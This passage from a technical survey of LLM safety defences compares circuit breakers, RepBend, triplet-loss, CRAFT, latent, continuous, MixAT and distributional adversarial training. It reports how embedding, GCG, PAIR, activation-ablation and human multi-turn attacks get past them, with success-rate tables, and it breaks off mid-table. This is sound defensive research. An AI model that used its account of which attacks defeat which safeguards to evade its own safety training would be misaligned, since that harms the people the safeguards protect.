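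The same attack succeeded on every request against three models without circuit breakers. These success rates show that the attack can bypass circuit breakers completely, but not whether circuit breakers made it take more time or resources.

Li and colleagues gave testers much more ordinary access, with only a chat window and no way to read the model's probabilities or write the start of its answers. For each of 240 HarmBench requests, up to three people tried independently for at most 30 minutes each. Successful attacks took an average of 13.9 minutes against the Llama-3 circuit-breaker model and 16.5 minutes against Cygnet.

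The human testers broke Cygnet more often than the simpler circuit-breaker model, even though Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better. The automated results therefore did not predict which model would better resist people. The teams and conditions varied somewhat between models, so the 19-point gap is approximate.

Human attackers had a lower success rate against circuit breakers than against the other three defences tested on Llama-3, so circuit breakers may have provided some protection. The amount is unknown because the human tests did not include an undefended Llama-3.

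*The Attacker Moves Second* reports the result most damaging to the original claim, because its attack required neither human testers nor control of the input vectors. The paper's main text gives one figure for circuit breakers and doesn't break it down by model. It also groups the method with defences trained on existing attacks, which doesn't quite fit, since Zou and colleagues trained on harmful text and not on jailbreaks. Still, the paper's explanation for the failure applies to both. Their training examples were fixed in advance and, unlike adversarial training, their training never searched for prompts that would get past the current model.

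Yousefpour and colleagues published RepBend after Schwinn and Geisler's stronger embedding attack had appeared, but they do not seem to have tested RepBend against it. The embedding attack they used succeeded on only 21.7% of requests against the released Mistral circuit-breaker model, which Schwinn and Geisler had broken completely. Its 2.5% success rate against RepBend is therefore not evidence that RepBend would resist the stronger attack.

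### Access, scope and usable answers

Zou and colleagues called embedding access "unrealistically strong" in their original paper. Schwinn and Geisler agree that it is unrealistic for a company's hosted model and say that it matters mainly for models with public weights. Even for those models, the practical danger from this attack is limited, because anyone who can download the defended Llama-3 can also download the original model, which has no circuit breakers.

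The attack matters more as a test of Zou and colleagues' claim that the training reduces the model's ability to produce harmful output, rather than just blocking particular ways of eliciting it. If some set of input vectors still elicits a harmful answer to every request, the model still has that ability. The narrower claim that circuit breakers make harmful output harder to elicit with the attacks in the original tests still holds.

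Zou and colleagues also limited their conclusion to single-turn conversations, which excludes the roughly 92% of successful human attacks on HarmBench that took more than one turn. But the argument for the method does not depend on the number of turns. If a harmful answer requires the same internal representation however the attacker obtains it, a multi-turn attack should trigger the circuit breaker too.

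An automated judge can mistake harmless answers for harmful ones, so some studies also checked answers by hand. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 outputs and found one that the judge had wrongly counted as harmful, though other answers to the same request were harmful. Among 20 answers that the judge had passed as harmless, three were harmful. In the human tests, an answer had to address the whole request, and the tester, a second person and GPT-4o all had to accept it. GPT-4o rejected about 12% of the answers from the circuit-breaker model that people had approved. *The Attacker Moves Second* also reports manual checks that its attacks had not merely exploited the scoring. Such checks confirm that an answer addresses the request, but not that its instructions are accurate or would work.

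For Cygnet, Li and colleagues counted only answers that came before the circuit breaker triggered, because the public chat page ended the conversation at that point. The programming interface they used let the conversation continue, and including later answers would have raised the success rate from 70.4% to 77.5%.

Testers reported that one gibberish answer from the Llama-3 circuit-breaker model usually spoiled the rest of the conversation, so they had to go back or start again. This slowed them down, but the defence also affected harmless questions. One tester found that the answer to a general question about what doctors do could turn into gibberish once it mentioned disease.

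## A triplet loss for language models

Circuit breakers and RepBend move the representations of harmful text away from their original positions, but neither loss directly separates harmful text from harmless text. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) added this separation and combined it with the earlier methods' aims in a triplet loss. The paper's basic Llama 3 model gave no harmful answers under two text attacks. Embedding attacks succeeded on 66% of requests according to one automated judge and 12% according to another.

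Two other groups compared the method with their own defences in 2026. Both found that the basic version resists optimised text suffixes, but they disagree about its side effects. There seems to be no published attack designed specifically against the method.

### Four aims and two triplet terms

As before, $h_0$ denotes the original model's representations and $h$ those of the model being trained. Each training text is a request together with its answer. For harmless texts $b_i$ and harmful texts $u_i$, Simko and colleagues want four properties:

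- $h(b_i)$ stays close to $h_0(b_i)$, so that the model behaves normally on harmless text.
- $h(u_i)$ moves away from $h_0(u_i)$, because the old position probably still leads to a harmful answer.
- $h(b_i)$ lies far from $h(u_i)$, so that the model can tell the two kinds of text apart.
- $h(u_i)$ lies close to $h(u_j)$, so that the model responds to all harmful requests in the same way, ideally with a refusal or a warning.

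Circuit breakers aim at the first two properties, and RepBend adds the fourth. The third is new.

The loss needs a reference point for harmful text. Simko and colleagues use the mean of the new harmful representations in the current batch, $\bar h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h(u_i)$. The two triplet terms are then

$$\mathcal{L}_B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\; d(h(b_i),h_0(b_i)) - d(h(b_i),\bar h) + m_b\big),$$

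$$\mathcal{L}_H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\; d(h(u_i),\bar h) - d(h(u_i),h_0(u_i)) + m_h\big).$$

In the first term, the anchor is a harmless text's new representation, the positive is its original representation, and the negative is the harmful mean. In the second, the anchor is a harmful text's new representation, the positive is the harmful mean, and the negative is the text's original representation.

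The full loss is $\alpha\mathcal{L}_B + \beta\mathcal{L}_H + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}$, with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The KL term has the same purpose as in RepBend.

Simko and colleagues define $d$ as an equal mix of Euclidean and cosine distance, with margins $m_b = 500$ and $m_h = 1500$. Since a cosine distance cannot exceed 2, almost all of the distance needed to meet these margins has to come from the Euclidean part.

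These margins also make the third property partly redundant. Treat $d$ as a purely Euclidean distance and suppose that the harmful term has reached zero. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(\bar h,h_0(u_i)) \;\ge\; d(h(u_i),h_0(u_i)) - d(h(u_i),\bar h) \;\ge\; 1500.$$

The harmful mean is then at least 1,500 from the original position of every harmful text in the batch. A harmless text that has not moved and that originally lay within 1,000 of one of those positions must therefore be at least 500 from the mean, which is all that the harmless term requires. In that case, the separation of harmless from harmful text follows from the other three properties.

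The loss moves the representations of harmful texts into one cluster, far from their original positions, but it doesn't train the model to refuse when a text lands in that cluster. The model could respond with a refusal or with gibberish.

### Circuit breakers and RepBend as special cases

Simko and colleagues show that both earlier losses follow from theirs with particular distances and margins. To obtain circuit breakers, set both distances to $\bar h$ to zero. Use the Euclidean distance with no margin for harmless text, and the cosine distance with a margin of 1 for harmful text. The harmless term becomes $\|h(b_i)-h_0(b_i)\|_2$, and the harmful term becomes

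$$\max\big(0,\; -[1-\cos(h(u_i),h_0(u_i))] + 1\big) = \max\big(0,\;\cos(h(u_i),h_0(u_i))\big).$$

These are the two terms of the circuit-breaker loss.

RepBend has no distance between harmless text and the harmful mean, but it does reward similarity among harmful representations. To express that reward as closeness to a mean, scale the $n$ harmful representations to length 1, call them $a_i$, and let $\mu$ be their mean. Then

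$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\cdot a_j = \frac{n\|\mu\|^2-1}{n-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big(1-\cos(a_i,\mu)\big) = 1-\|\mu\|.$$

The left-hand quantity is the average similarity between pairs, and the right-hand one is the average cosine distance to the mean. Both depend only on the length of $\mu$, so raising the first lowers the second. The two aims therefore match, although the quantities are different functions of that length.

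Training can lower RepBend's other loss term for harmful text indefinitely. In the triplet form, this corresponds to a margin too large for training to reach. With a finite margin, moving the representations of harmful text further no longer lowers the loss once they have moved far enough, so the result depends less on when training stops.

### Hard negatives from an attack inside the network

Llama 3 already refuses most plain harmful requests, so its representations of these requests may differ from its representations when an attack succeeds. Simko and colleagues therefore trained a second version with adversarial hard negatives, which are harmful representations that resemble harmless ones. They inserted a small linear module between two layers, trained it to make the model give harmful answers, and collected harmful representations while it was active.

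Every 30 steps, they replace the module with a new one at a random layer between 0 and 20. They update it every second step so that it keeps up with the changing model. The module supplies 30% of the harmful representations, and ordinary harmful text supplies the other 70%. The idea comes from latent adversarial training, in which the training attack perturbs activations instead of searching for prompts.

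"Hard negative" is a loose name for these examples. They are anchors in the harmful term, as attacked images are in Mao and colleagues' method. They act as negatives only in the harmless term, by contributing to the mean.

Both versions trained for 1,100 steps on data drawn from 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful texts. The harmful texts included jailbreaks from existing collections, so jailbreaks in general were not new to the models. The version with hard negatives took up to 12 hours on one GPU, far longer than circuit breakers took.

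### Results on Llama 3

Simko and colleagues tested five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct: the original, the released circuit-breaker and RepBend models, and their own two triplet models. They used two text attacks, GCG and REINFORCE-GCG, and an embedding attack. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model start its answer by complying, while REINFORCE-GCG rewards suffixes that lead to answers a judge finds harmful. The embedding attack adds freely chosen input vectors to the request.

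The table gives attack success rates according to two judges, HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

| Model | REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench | REINFORCE-GCG, StrongREJECT | GCG, HarmBench | GCG, StrongREJECT | Embedding, HarmBench | Embedding, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.50% | 40.00% | 31.25% | 18.75% | 100.00% | 90.24% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.75% | 3.75% | 2.86% | 1.43% | 90.24% | 29.27% |
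| RepBend | 11.25% | 6.25% | 2.86% | 0.00% | 73.17% | 39.02% |
| Triplet | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 65.85% | 12.20% |
| Triplet, hard negatives | 3.75% | 2.50% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 75.61% | 4.88% |

For the text attacks, Simko and colleagues made one attempt at each of 80 HarmBench requests. But the GCG rates for circuit breakers and RepBend are multiples of 1/70, so those two models were probably tested with GCG on only 70 requests. For the embedding attack, they made six attempts at each of 41 requests and counted the most harmful answer.

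The samples are small, so no successes in 80 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 4%. GCG hardly separates the defences, because it succeeded at most twice against circuit breakers and RepBend. REINFORCE-GCG is more informative. As scored by the HarmBench judge, it succeeded 11 times against circuit breakers, nine times against RepBend, three times against the triplet model with hard negatives and never against the basic triplet model.

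### Why the judges disagree

The HarmBench judge is a language model that labels each answer as harmful or not. StrongREJECT uses a smaller language model to score harmfulness from 0 to 1, and Simko and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success. They think the HarmBench judge's label often depends on the first few words of an answer, even when the rest is incoherent.

Embedding attacks are especially likely to produce such answers. The attacker optimises the input vectors until the model starts to comply, and the defence may then turn the rest of the answer into gibberish. HarmBench counts many of these broken answers as successes, while StrongREJECT does not. On the model with hard negatives, HarmBench counted 31 successes out of 41 and StrongREJECT counted two.

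The choice of judge also changes the ranking. Hard negatives make the triplet model look worse under the HarmBench judge and better under StrongREJECT, though the StrongREJECT difference is only three requests. RepBend does better than circuit breakers under HarmBench but worse under StrongREJECT.

StrongREJECT probably better measures whether the attacker got a usable answer. HarmBench is closer to measuring whether the attack got past the initial refusal, which also matters because an attacker may be able to build on a response that begins by complying.

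The paper's two headline results use different judges and different triplet models. It reports that the model with hard negatives cut the success rate of embedding attacks from 29% to 5%, as judged by StrongREJECT, and that the basic model cut REINFORCE-GCG's from 14% to 0%, as judged by HarmBench. With HarmBench as the judge for both attacks, the model with hard negatives cut the success rate from 90% to 76% for embedding attacks and from 14% to 4% for REINFORCE-GCG.

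### Six settings for one attack

The six embedding attempts differed in learning rate, starting text and stopping point. The learning rate ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1, and each attempt ran for at most 1,000 steps. Simko and colleagues used a different optimiser from the original circuit-breaker evaluation and started from phrases that encourage a full answer, rather than from a meaningless string of letters.

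The table gives the mean success rate over the six settings, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.3% (54–98%) | 53.3% (24–73%) |
| Circuit breakers | 38.7% (27–54%) | 6.9% (0–12%) |
| RepBend | 24.5% (2–37%) | 8.5% (2–20%) |
| Triplet | 23.8% (17–32%) | 2.4% (0–10%) |
| Triplet, hard negatives | 24.4% (10–41%) | 0.5% (0–2%) |

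The comparison between the two older defences, circuit breakers and RepBend, could have been reversed by the choice of attack setting. As scored by StrongREJECT, one setting succeeded on 12% of requests against circuit breakers and 2% against RepBend, while another succeeded on 2% against circuit breakers and 20% against RepBend. As scored by HarmBench, the mean attack success rates for RepBend and the two triplet models are nearly the same.

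Different settings succeeded on different requests, so the combined rates are much higher than the means. If the six settings had succeeded independently against the model with hard negatives, at least one would have worked on about 83% of requests by HarmBench, compared with the measured rate of 76%. Since the successes overlapped so little, a seventh or eighth setting would probably have raised the rate further.

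### What each part of the loss contributes

The released circuit-breaker and RepBend models differ from the triplet models in training data and other details as well as the loss, so Simko and colleagues also trained two reduced versions of their model. The first omits both distances to the harmful mean, which makes it similar to circuit breakers. The second restores clustering of harmful text but not its separation from harmless text, which makes it similar to RepBend with a finite margin.

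| Training loss | GCG, HarmBench | Embedding, HarmBench | Embedding, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distances to the mean | 7.14% | 92.68% | 21.95% |
| With clustering of harmful text | 1.43% | 78.05% | 7.32% |
| With clustering and separation | 0.00% | 65.85% | 12.20% |
| With hard negatives as well | 0.00% | 75.61% | 4.88% |

Clustering gave the clearest gain, reducing successful embedding attacks from 38 to 32 out of 41 by HarmBench scoring and from nine to three by StrongREJECT scoring. Adding separation reduced the HarmBench count further to 27 but raised the StrongREJECT count to five. Simko and colleagues conclude that the separation term is important, but these results are too mixed to show that. Given the geometry of the margins, clustering harmful text far from its origin may already separate it from harmless text, which could explain the mixed results.

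They also say that the second reduced version consistently beats RepBend. Under embedding attacks, it does when measured by StrongREJECT (7.32% against 39.02%) but not when measured by HarmBench (78.05% against 73.17%).

### Side effects and the Mistral model

The triplet models kept nearly all of Llama 3's measured ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the original model scored 63.7%, the basic triplet model 63.9% and the one with hard negatives 63.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three models scored 75.4%, 74.3% and 74.9%, in the same order.

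RepBend did much worse on tests that require written answers. Its GSM8K score was 49.1%, and its score on the written part of TruthfulQA fell from 46.4% to 2.1%. In one example, the model began a sum about ants and bugs correctly and then produced gibberish. Multiple-choice tests can miss this failure because the model does not have to write anything. None of these tests measures how the triplet models handle harmless requests that sound harmful.

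Simko and colleagues also trained a basic triplet model from Mistral-7B-Instruct with the same settings, and tested it only with embedding attacks. The attacks succeeded on 34.15% of requests when scored with StrongREJECT, compared with 41.46% for circuit breakers and 92.68% for the original model. When scored with HarmBench, they succeeded more often against the triplet model (97.56%) than against circuit breakers (85.37%). Simko and colleagues acknowledge that Mistral remains more vulnerable and may need its own tuning. The fixed margins could be part of the problem, since the same Euclidean distance can be a much larger change in one network than in another.

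### Translated and re-capitalised text

Simko and colleagues also tested whether their training affects harmful text in unfamiliar forms. They took 159 HarmBench requests with harmful answers, randomly changed the capitalisation, and translated the text into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Ukrainian. If $A(u_i)$ is the set of altered versions of text $u_i$, their measure is the average over texts of

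$$\min_{a\in A(u_i)} \frac{d(h(a),h_0(a))}{d(h(u_i),h_0(u_i))}.$$

The numerator is how far training moved the representation of an altered text, and the denominator is how far it moved that of the plain text. A ratio near 1 means training moved even the least affected altered version almost as far as the plain text. A ratio near 0 means training hardly moved at least one altered version.

With Euclidean distance, the average was 0.63 for circuit breakers, 0.70 for RepBend and 0.80 for both triplet models. With cosine distance, it was 0.49 for circuit breakers, 0.64 for RepBend, 0.66 for the basic triplet model and 0.70 for the one with hard negatives. The ratios for Ukrainian were among the lowest for every defence, while those for the other European languages were mostly close to 0.9 or above.

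These results show that the change in representation carries over to new languages, but not that the model refuses harmful requests in them. The test supplies the harmful answer along with the request, so the model never has to write one. If training moves plain English text by 10 units and Ukrainian text by 8, the ratio is 0.8, whether or not 8 units are enough to stop a harmful answer. A defence that moved all text equally, including harmless text, would score a perfect 1.

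The ratio is also a poor predictor of attack success. RepBend and the reduced triplet model that resembles it both have a ratio of 0.64 with cosine distance, but embedding attacks succeeded five times as often against RepBend, as measured by StrongREJECT.

### How far the attacks were adaptive

All three attacks optimised their inputs against the defended model, but none targeted the triplet loss. An attack designed to do so could add the loss's distances to its objective, for example by rewarding inputs whose representations stay away from the new harmful cluster. Tramèr and colleagues recommend a similar attack, called a feature adversary, for image classifiers.

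The embedding attack was still reasonably strong. Its best single setting succeeded on 54% of requests against the Llama 3 circuit-breaker model, as scored by HarmBench. Schwinn and Geisler's attack had a similar success rate on that model with one answer per request, though the requests and scoring may differ. Their attack reached 100% with 20 answers per request, which Simko and colleagues did not try.

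Simko and colleagues say in their limitations that attacks might reach high success rates with more settings or more attempts. They don't claim robustness to every attack, especially not to attacks on representations. They used only 80 requests for the text attacks because each REINFORCE-GCG run took two GPU-hours. They also did not test multi-turn attacks, which had worked well against circuit breakers.

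### Comparisons by other groups

Both independent comparisons come from researchers proposing rival defences, and neither includes an embedding attack on the triplet model. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) studied suffixes that an attacker optimises on one model and then uses against another. Of 1,900 prompts with these suffixes, 0.1% succeeded against the Llama 3 triplet model and 1.8% against the Mistral one. The Mistral result is an improvement, since about 36% succeeded against the undefended model.

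The side effects were much worse than in the original tests. Wertheizer and colleagues measured how often a model gives a garbled answer to a harmless request that sounds harmful. The rate was 28.4% for the Llama 3 triplet model and 33.6% for the Mistral one. Circuit breakers had a higher rate on Llama 3, at 77.1%. The Mistral triplet model's MMLU score also fell by 32.3 points, whereas Simko and colleagues had found almost no change. Wertheizer and colleagues seem to have trained the triplet models themselves, so the difference may mean that the method is sensitive to training settings.

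*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) tested both triplet versions of Llama 3 and averaged the verdicts of three judges. GCG succeeded on 0.4% of requests against the basic version, compared with 27.7% against the undefended model. But PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded on 39.8%, compared with 55.1% without a defence. PAIR was missing from the original tests, and this result suggests the triplet loss protects much less against rewording than against optimised suffixes. PAIR also succeeded on between 30% and 39% of requests against the other trained defences.

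Muhamed and colleagues also attacked the model's activations. Their attack estimates the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then removes the part of the activations that lies along that difference while the model runs. It succeeded on 85.1% of requests against the undefended model, 18.1% against the basic triplet model and 1.1% against circuit breakers. The triplet loss therefore protected substantially against this attack too, but less than circuit breakers, the simpler method it extends.

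Muhamed and colleagues' results for the version with hard negatives are difficult to reconcile with the original ones. Their model complied with 25.6% of plain harmful requests, compared with 3.8% for the undefended model, and GCG succeeded 22.2% of the time, whereas Simko and colleagues had measured 0%. Training probably went wrong if the defence made the model comply with more plain harmful requests, so their model may not match the original.

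The two groups also disagree about the basic version's side effects. Wertheizer and colleagues found that it raised over-refusal on XSTest by 15.6 points for Llama 3. Muhamed and colleagues found that the triplet model answered 98.0% of the test's harmless prompts, slightly more than the undefended model.

### CRAFT and reasoning models

*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related loss to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model can describe harmful content in its reasoning and then refuse the request. The paper's method, CRAFT, aims to make both the reasoning and the answer safe.

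CRAFT takes the representation of the last reasoning token and maps it to a vector $z$ of length 1. It keeps one centre for safe reasoning, one for unsafe reasoning and one for reasoning that needs a second look. Its triplet term is

$$\max\big(0,\;\eta - z\cdot\mu_{\text{safe}} + z\cdot\mu_{\text{unsafe}}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the margin. Because $z$ has a fixed length, the network cannot meet the margin by enlarging its representations.

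A second stage uses reinforcement learning. It rewards the model when the representation of its reasoning lies near the safe centre, when a text judge rates its answer as safe, and when these two assessments agree.

On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, CRAFT lowered the average harmfulness score of final answers from 0.370 to 0.056 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 0.450 to 0.001 for a Llama-based reasoning model. The StrongREJECT judge that produced these scores also supplied the text reward in training, so the models may have learned to score well with that judge. Luo and colleagues found similar reductions with a second judge, LlamaGuard, but it is not fully independent either, because it helped validate the safety labels on the reasoning examples.

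Removing the contrastive stage raised the average harmfulness score on Qwen3 from 0.099 to 0.423, close to the undefended model's 0.524. This also removed two of the three rewards, which depend on that stage, so the result does not isolate the effect of the triplet term.

The tests included several automated jailbreak methods, such as PAIR and AutoDAN. Luo and colleagues say they have not yet tested CRAFT against fully adaptive attacks on its representation-based safety mechanism. They compared CRAFT with six defences for reasoning models but not with circuit breakers, RepBend or the triplet loss of Simko and colleagues, so it is unknown whether CRAFT is more robust than those methods.

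## Representation losses compared with broader training attacks

Circuit breakers, RepBend and the triplet defence are meant to stop unseen attacks by applying a loss to the model's internal representations, and most of their training texts come from fixed collections. Other researchers keep an ordinary loss on the model's output and train on a wider range of attacks. If that protects models equally well, the form of the loss may matter less than the papers on representation losses suggest.

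Robustness to new attacks improved greatly in several experiments that changed the training attacks but kept the loss nearly the same. The gains were largest for test attacks that resembled the ones added to training. The most robust models also refused many harmless requests. The main comparisons of these methods do not include the triplet defence.

### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training alters a model's input. Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters a representation partway through the network and trains the model to give the right output anyway. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

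$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon} L\big(g(h(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

LAT's training attack acts on the model's representations, but the loss depends only on the output, so LAT is not a representation-space objective.

The case for LAT is that it can cover attacks nobody has thought of. If an unseen attack changes $x$ to $x'$, and $h(x')$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $h(x)$, the training attack can reach the same internal state without anyone having to find $x'$. However, the defender cannot tell which unseen inputs fall within this limit. Casper and colleagues say that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

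Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training (LAT) on ImageNet classifiers with 18 attacks from a later version of Kang and colleagues' benchmark, none of them used in training. LAT gave the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and accuracy under these attacks. In most runs, ordinary adversarial training with $\ell_p$ attacks made the classifier less robust to the new attacks. LAT's advantage was much smaller in a text classifier tested on human-written adversarial examples, and the study did not include jailbreaks. Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by comparing clean and robust performance across layers, so the test attacks may have influenced the choice.

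Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version for that purpose. They searched for perturbations that make the model give a particular harmful answer, and trained the model to refuse despite them. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they perturbed both the input vectors and the inner layers. Compared with refusal training without perturbations, this cut the success rate of PAIR from 14.3% to 3.3%, of prefilled answers from 13.5% to 6.8%, and of GCG from 3.9% to 0.9%. The score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%.

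This comparison does not separate the effect of perturbing inner layers from that of perturbing the input vectors. The success rates may also be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers their judge counted as harmful were false positives.

### Continuous adversarial training

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs only the input vectors. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* because searching for actual attack text at every training step takes a lot of computation. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes, needs about 299 times as much computation as CAT.

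For a harmful request $x$, let $y$ be a harmful answer and $y_{\text{ref}}$ a refusal. The attack finds a perturbation $\delta$, limited in size for each word, that makes $y$ as likely as possible. The weight update then lowers

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x+\delta),$$

and a further term preserves the model's answers to ordinary requests.

Most perturbed vectors don't correspond to real words, so protection against text attacks has to be tested. On the small open model Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after CAT training and 40% after R2D2 training. PAIR still succeeded often against two of the other models trained with CAT.

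The training attack was essential, because robustness did not improve when Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a closely related loss but no perturbations. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG, although the stated p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models.

Protection depended on how requests were worded. The training requests were mostly commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models and the R2D2 model refused both harmful and harmless requests worded as commands but accepted the same requests in another style. The R2D2 model even refused to tell a story when the request was a command, because its training had covered this style of sentence better than it had covered harmful content.

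### MixAT: perturbations around rewritten prompts

CAT covers a small region around each plain request, and a rewritten version of the request may lie far outside it. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MIXAT*, therefore also place such regions around rewritten prompts. If $R(x)$ is the set of rewritten versions of $x$, the allowed set is

$$\{x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\}.$$

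Half of the training batches use rewritten prompts and half use plain ones. The loss has the same form as in CAT, so comparing the two methods nearly isolates the effect of the training attacks.

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on 40 HarmBench requests. PAP is the rewriting method that MixAT uses in training. The "at least one" column counts a request as broken if any of seven tests produced a harmful answer: PAP, PAIR, GCG, hand-written jailbreaks, TAP, AutoDAN and the plain request. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered.

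| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Hand-written | At least one | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 30.0% | 70.0% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| LAT, released model | 22.5% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 63.6% |
| Rewritten prompts only | 2.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
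| MixAT with some GCG | 0.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

CAT protected well against GCG but not against PAIR, while training on rewritten prompts alone protected well against PAIR but not against GCG. MixAT reduced the "at least one" rate from 82.5% with CAT to 25.0%. On Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, it reduced the rate from 92.5% to 15.0%.

MixAT's main remaining weakness was GCG. Using GCG suffixes in a tenth of the training mixture cut that attack's success rate from 22.5% to 2.5% but made training take nearly eight times as long. Most of the protection against C&W in Li and colleagues' image ensemble also came from including C&W in the mixture. MixAT was not trained on PAIR or TAP, but both reword the request, as PAP does, so MixAT's success against them shows protection within a broad family of attacks.

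When Dékány and colleagues generated all the training attacks in advance on the original model, instead of regenerating them as the model changed, the "at least one" rate for Llama 3 rose from 25.0% to 52.5%.

These gains came with many refusals, as MixAT answered only 40.0% of the harmless requests. The small sample limits precision, since each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The abstract of *MIXAT* reports scores above 50% for earlier defences on the "at least one" measure, but the released LAT model scored 40.0%. Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce that model's robustness with its public training code.

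### Why "at least one" is stricter than an average

Let $s_{ab}$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on request $b$ and 0 otherwise, for $A$ attacks and $B$ requests. Then

$$\frac1B\sum_b\max_a s_{ab}\;\ge\;\max_a\frac1B\sum_b s_{ab}\;\ge\;\frac1{AB}\sum_{a,b}s_{ab}.$$

The left-hand side is the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds, the middle is the success rate of the best single attack, and the right-hand side is the average success rate across attacks. The three are equal only if every attack succeeds on exactly the same requests.

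Against the CAT model, the best single attack, PAIR, succeeds on 70.0% of the 40 requests, and an attacker who can try all seven attacks would succeed on 82.5%. The seven success rates average only 22.9%, so the average alone makes the model look fairly safe.

AutoAttack uses the same rule for images. Adding an attack cannot lower the "at least one" rate, so rates based on different sets of attacks are not comparable.

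### Distributional adversarial training

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) distinguishes two sources of error in adversarial training. The first is local error, because the training attack may miss the worst perturbation near a given prompt. The second is poor coverage, because the training prompts may represent only a small part of the language people use. CAT and LAT address the local error, but a model trained with them can still fail on an ordinary rewording or a translation that its training data lacked.

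Let $\ell(x,y)$ be the worst loss that a perturbation near prompt $x$ can cause, where $y$ is a harmful response. Training minimises the average of $\ell$ over $n$ examples, but the defender cares about its average over natural language:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(x_i,y_i),\qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\tilde q}\,\ell(x,y).$$

Here $\tilde q$ is the natural distribution of prompts and responses, restricted to harmful responses.

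To cover more of this distribution, Hu and colleagues use a diffusion language model, which models prompts and responses jointly and can generate prompts to fit a given response. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_{\text{harm}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot\mid y)}\Big[\max_\delta L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,y,y_{\text{ref}})\Big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

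The two expectations average over harmful responses from a dataset and then over prompts from the diffusion model. The maximum is CAT's perturbation attack, and the KL term has the same purpose as in RepBend.

### The fidelity bound

Hu and colleagues prove that the risk on diffusion-generated prompts, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$, approximates the population risk under two assumptions. The loss must be bounded, $|\ell|\le M$, and the diffusion model must be faithful to natural language:

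$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tilde q}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\tilde q(\cdot\mid y),\,p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot\mid y)\big)\Big]\le\tau.$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions can give to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. The result is

$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\tau.$$

For a fixed response, the averages of a function bounded by $M$ under two distributions differ by at most $2M$ times the total variation distance between those distributions. Averaging over responses gives the bound.

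The guarantee depends mostly on the assumption, because nobody knows the true distribution of prompts well enough to measure $\tau$. Two risks between $-M$ and $M$ can't differ by more than $2M$, so the bound is uninformative when $\tau$ is close to 1. Small errors in each word can add up over a long prompt, so $\tau$ could well be large. The actual training set also differs from the one in the theorem, because Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each behaviour and kept only the 16 that produced the most harmful answers.

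Even with a perfect diffusion model, a low population risk would not guarantee robustness, because that risk is an average over natural prompts and an attacker can choose the prompt. A style that accounts for one in 10,000 natural prompts barely affects the average, but an attacker who discovers it can use it every time.

### Results by attack

The table shows Hu and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B on 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench. An attack succeeds if the StrongREJECT judge counts any of the model's answers as harmful. BoN tries 1,000 random variations of a request, while "repeated" sends the plain request 1,000 times. The "diffusion" attack, which the paper calls Inpainting, uses about 1,000 prompts from a diffusion language model. MixAT is the version trained with GCG.

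| Training | GCG | PAIR | BoN | Repeated | Diffusion | At least one | XSTest answered | MMLU |
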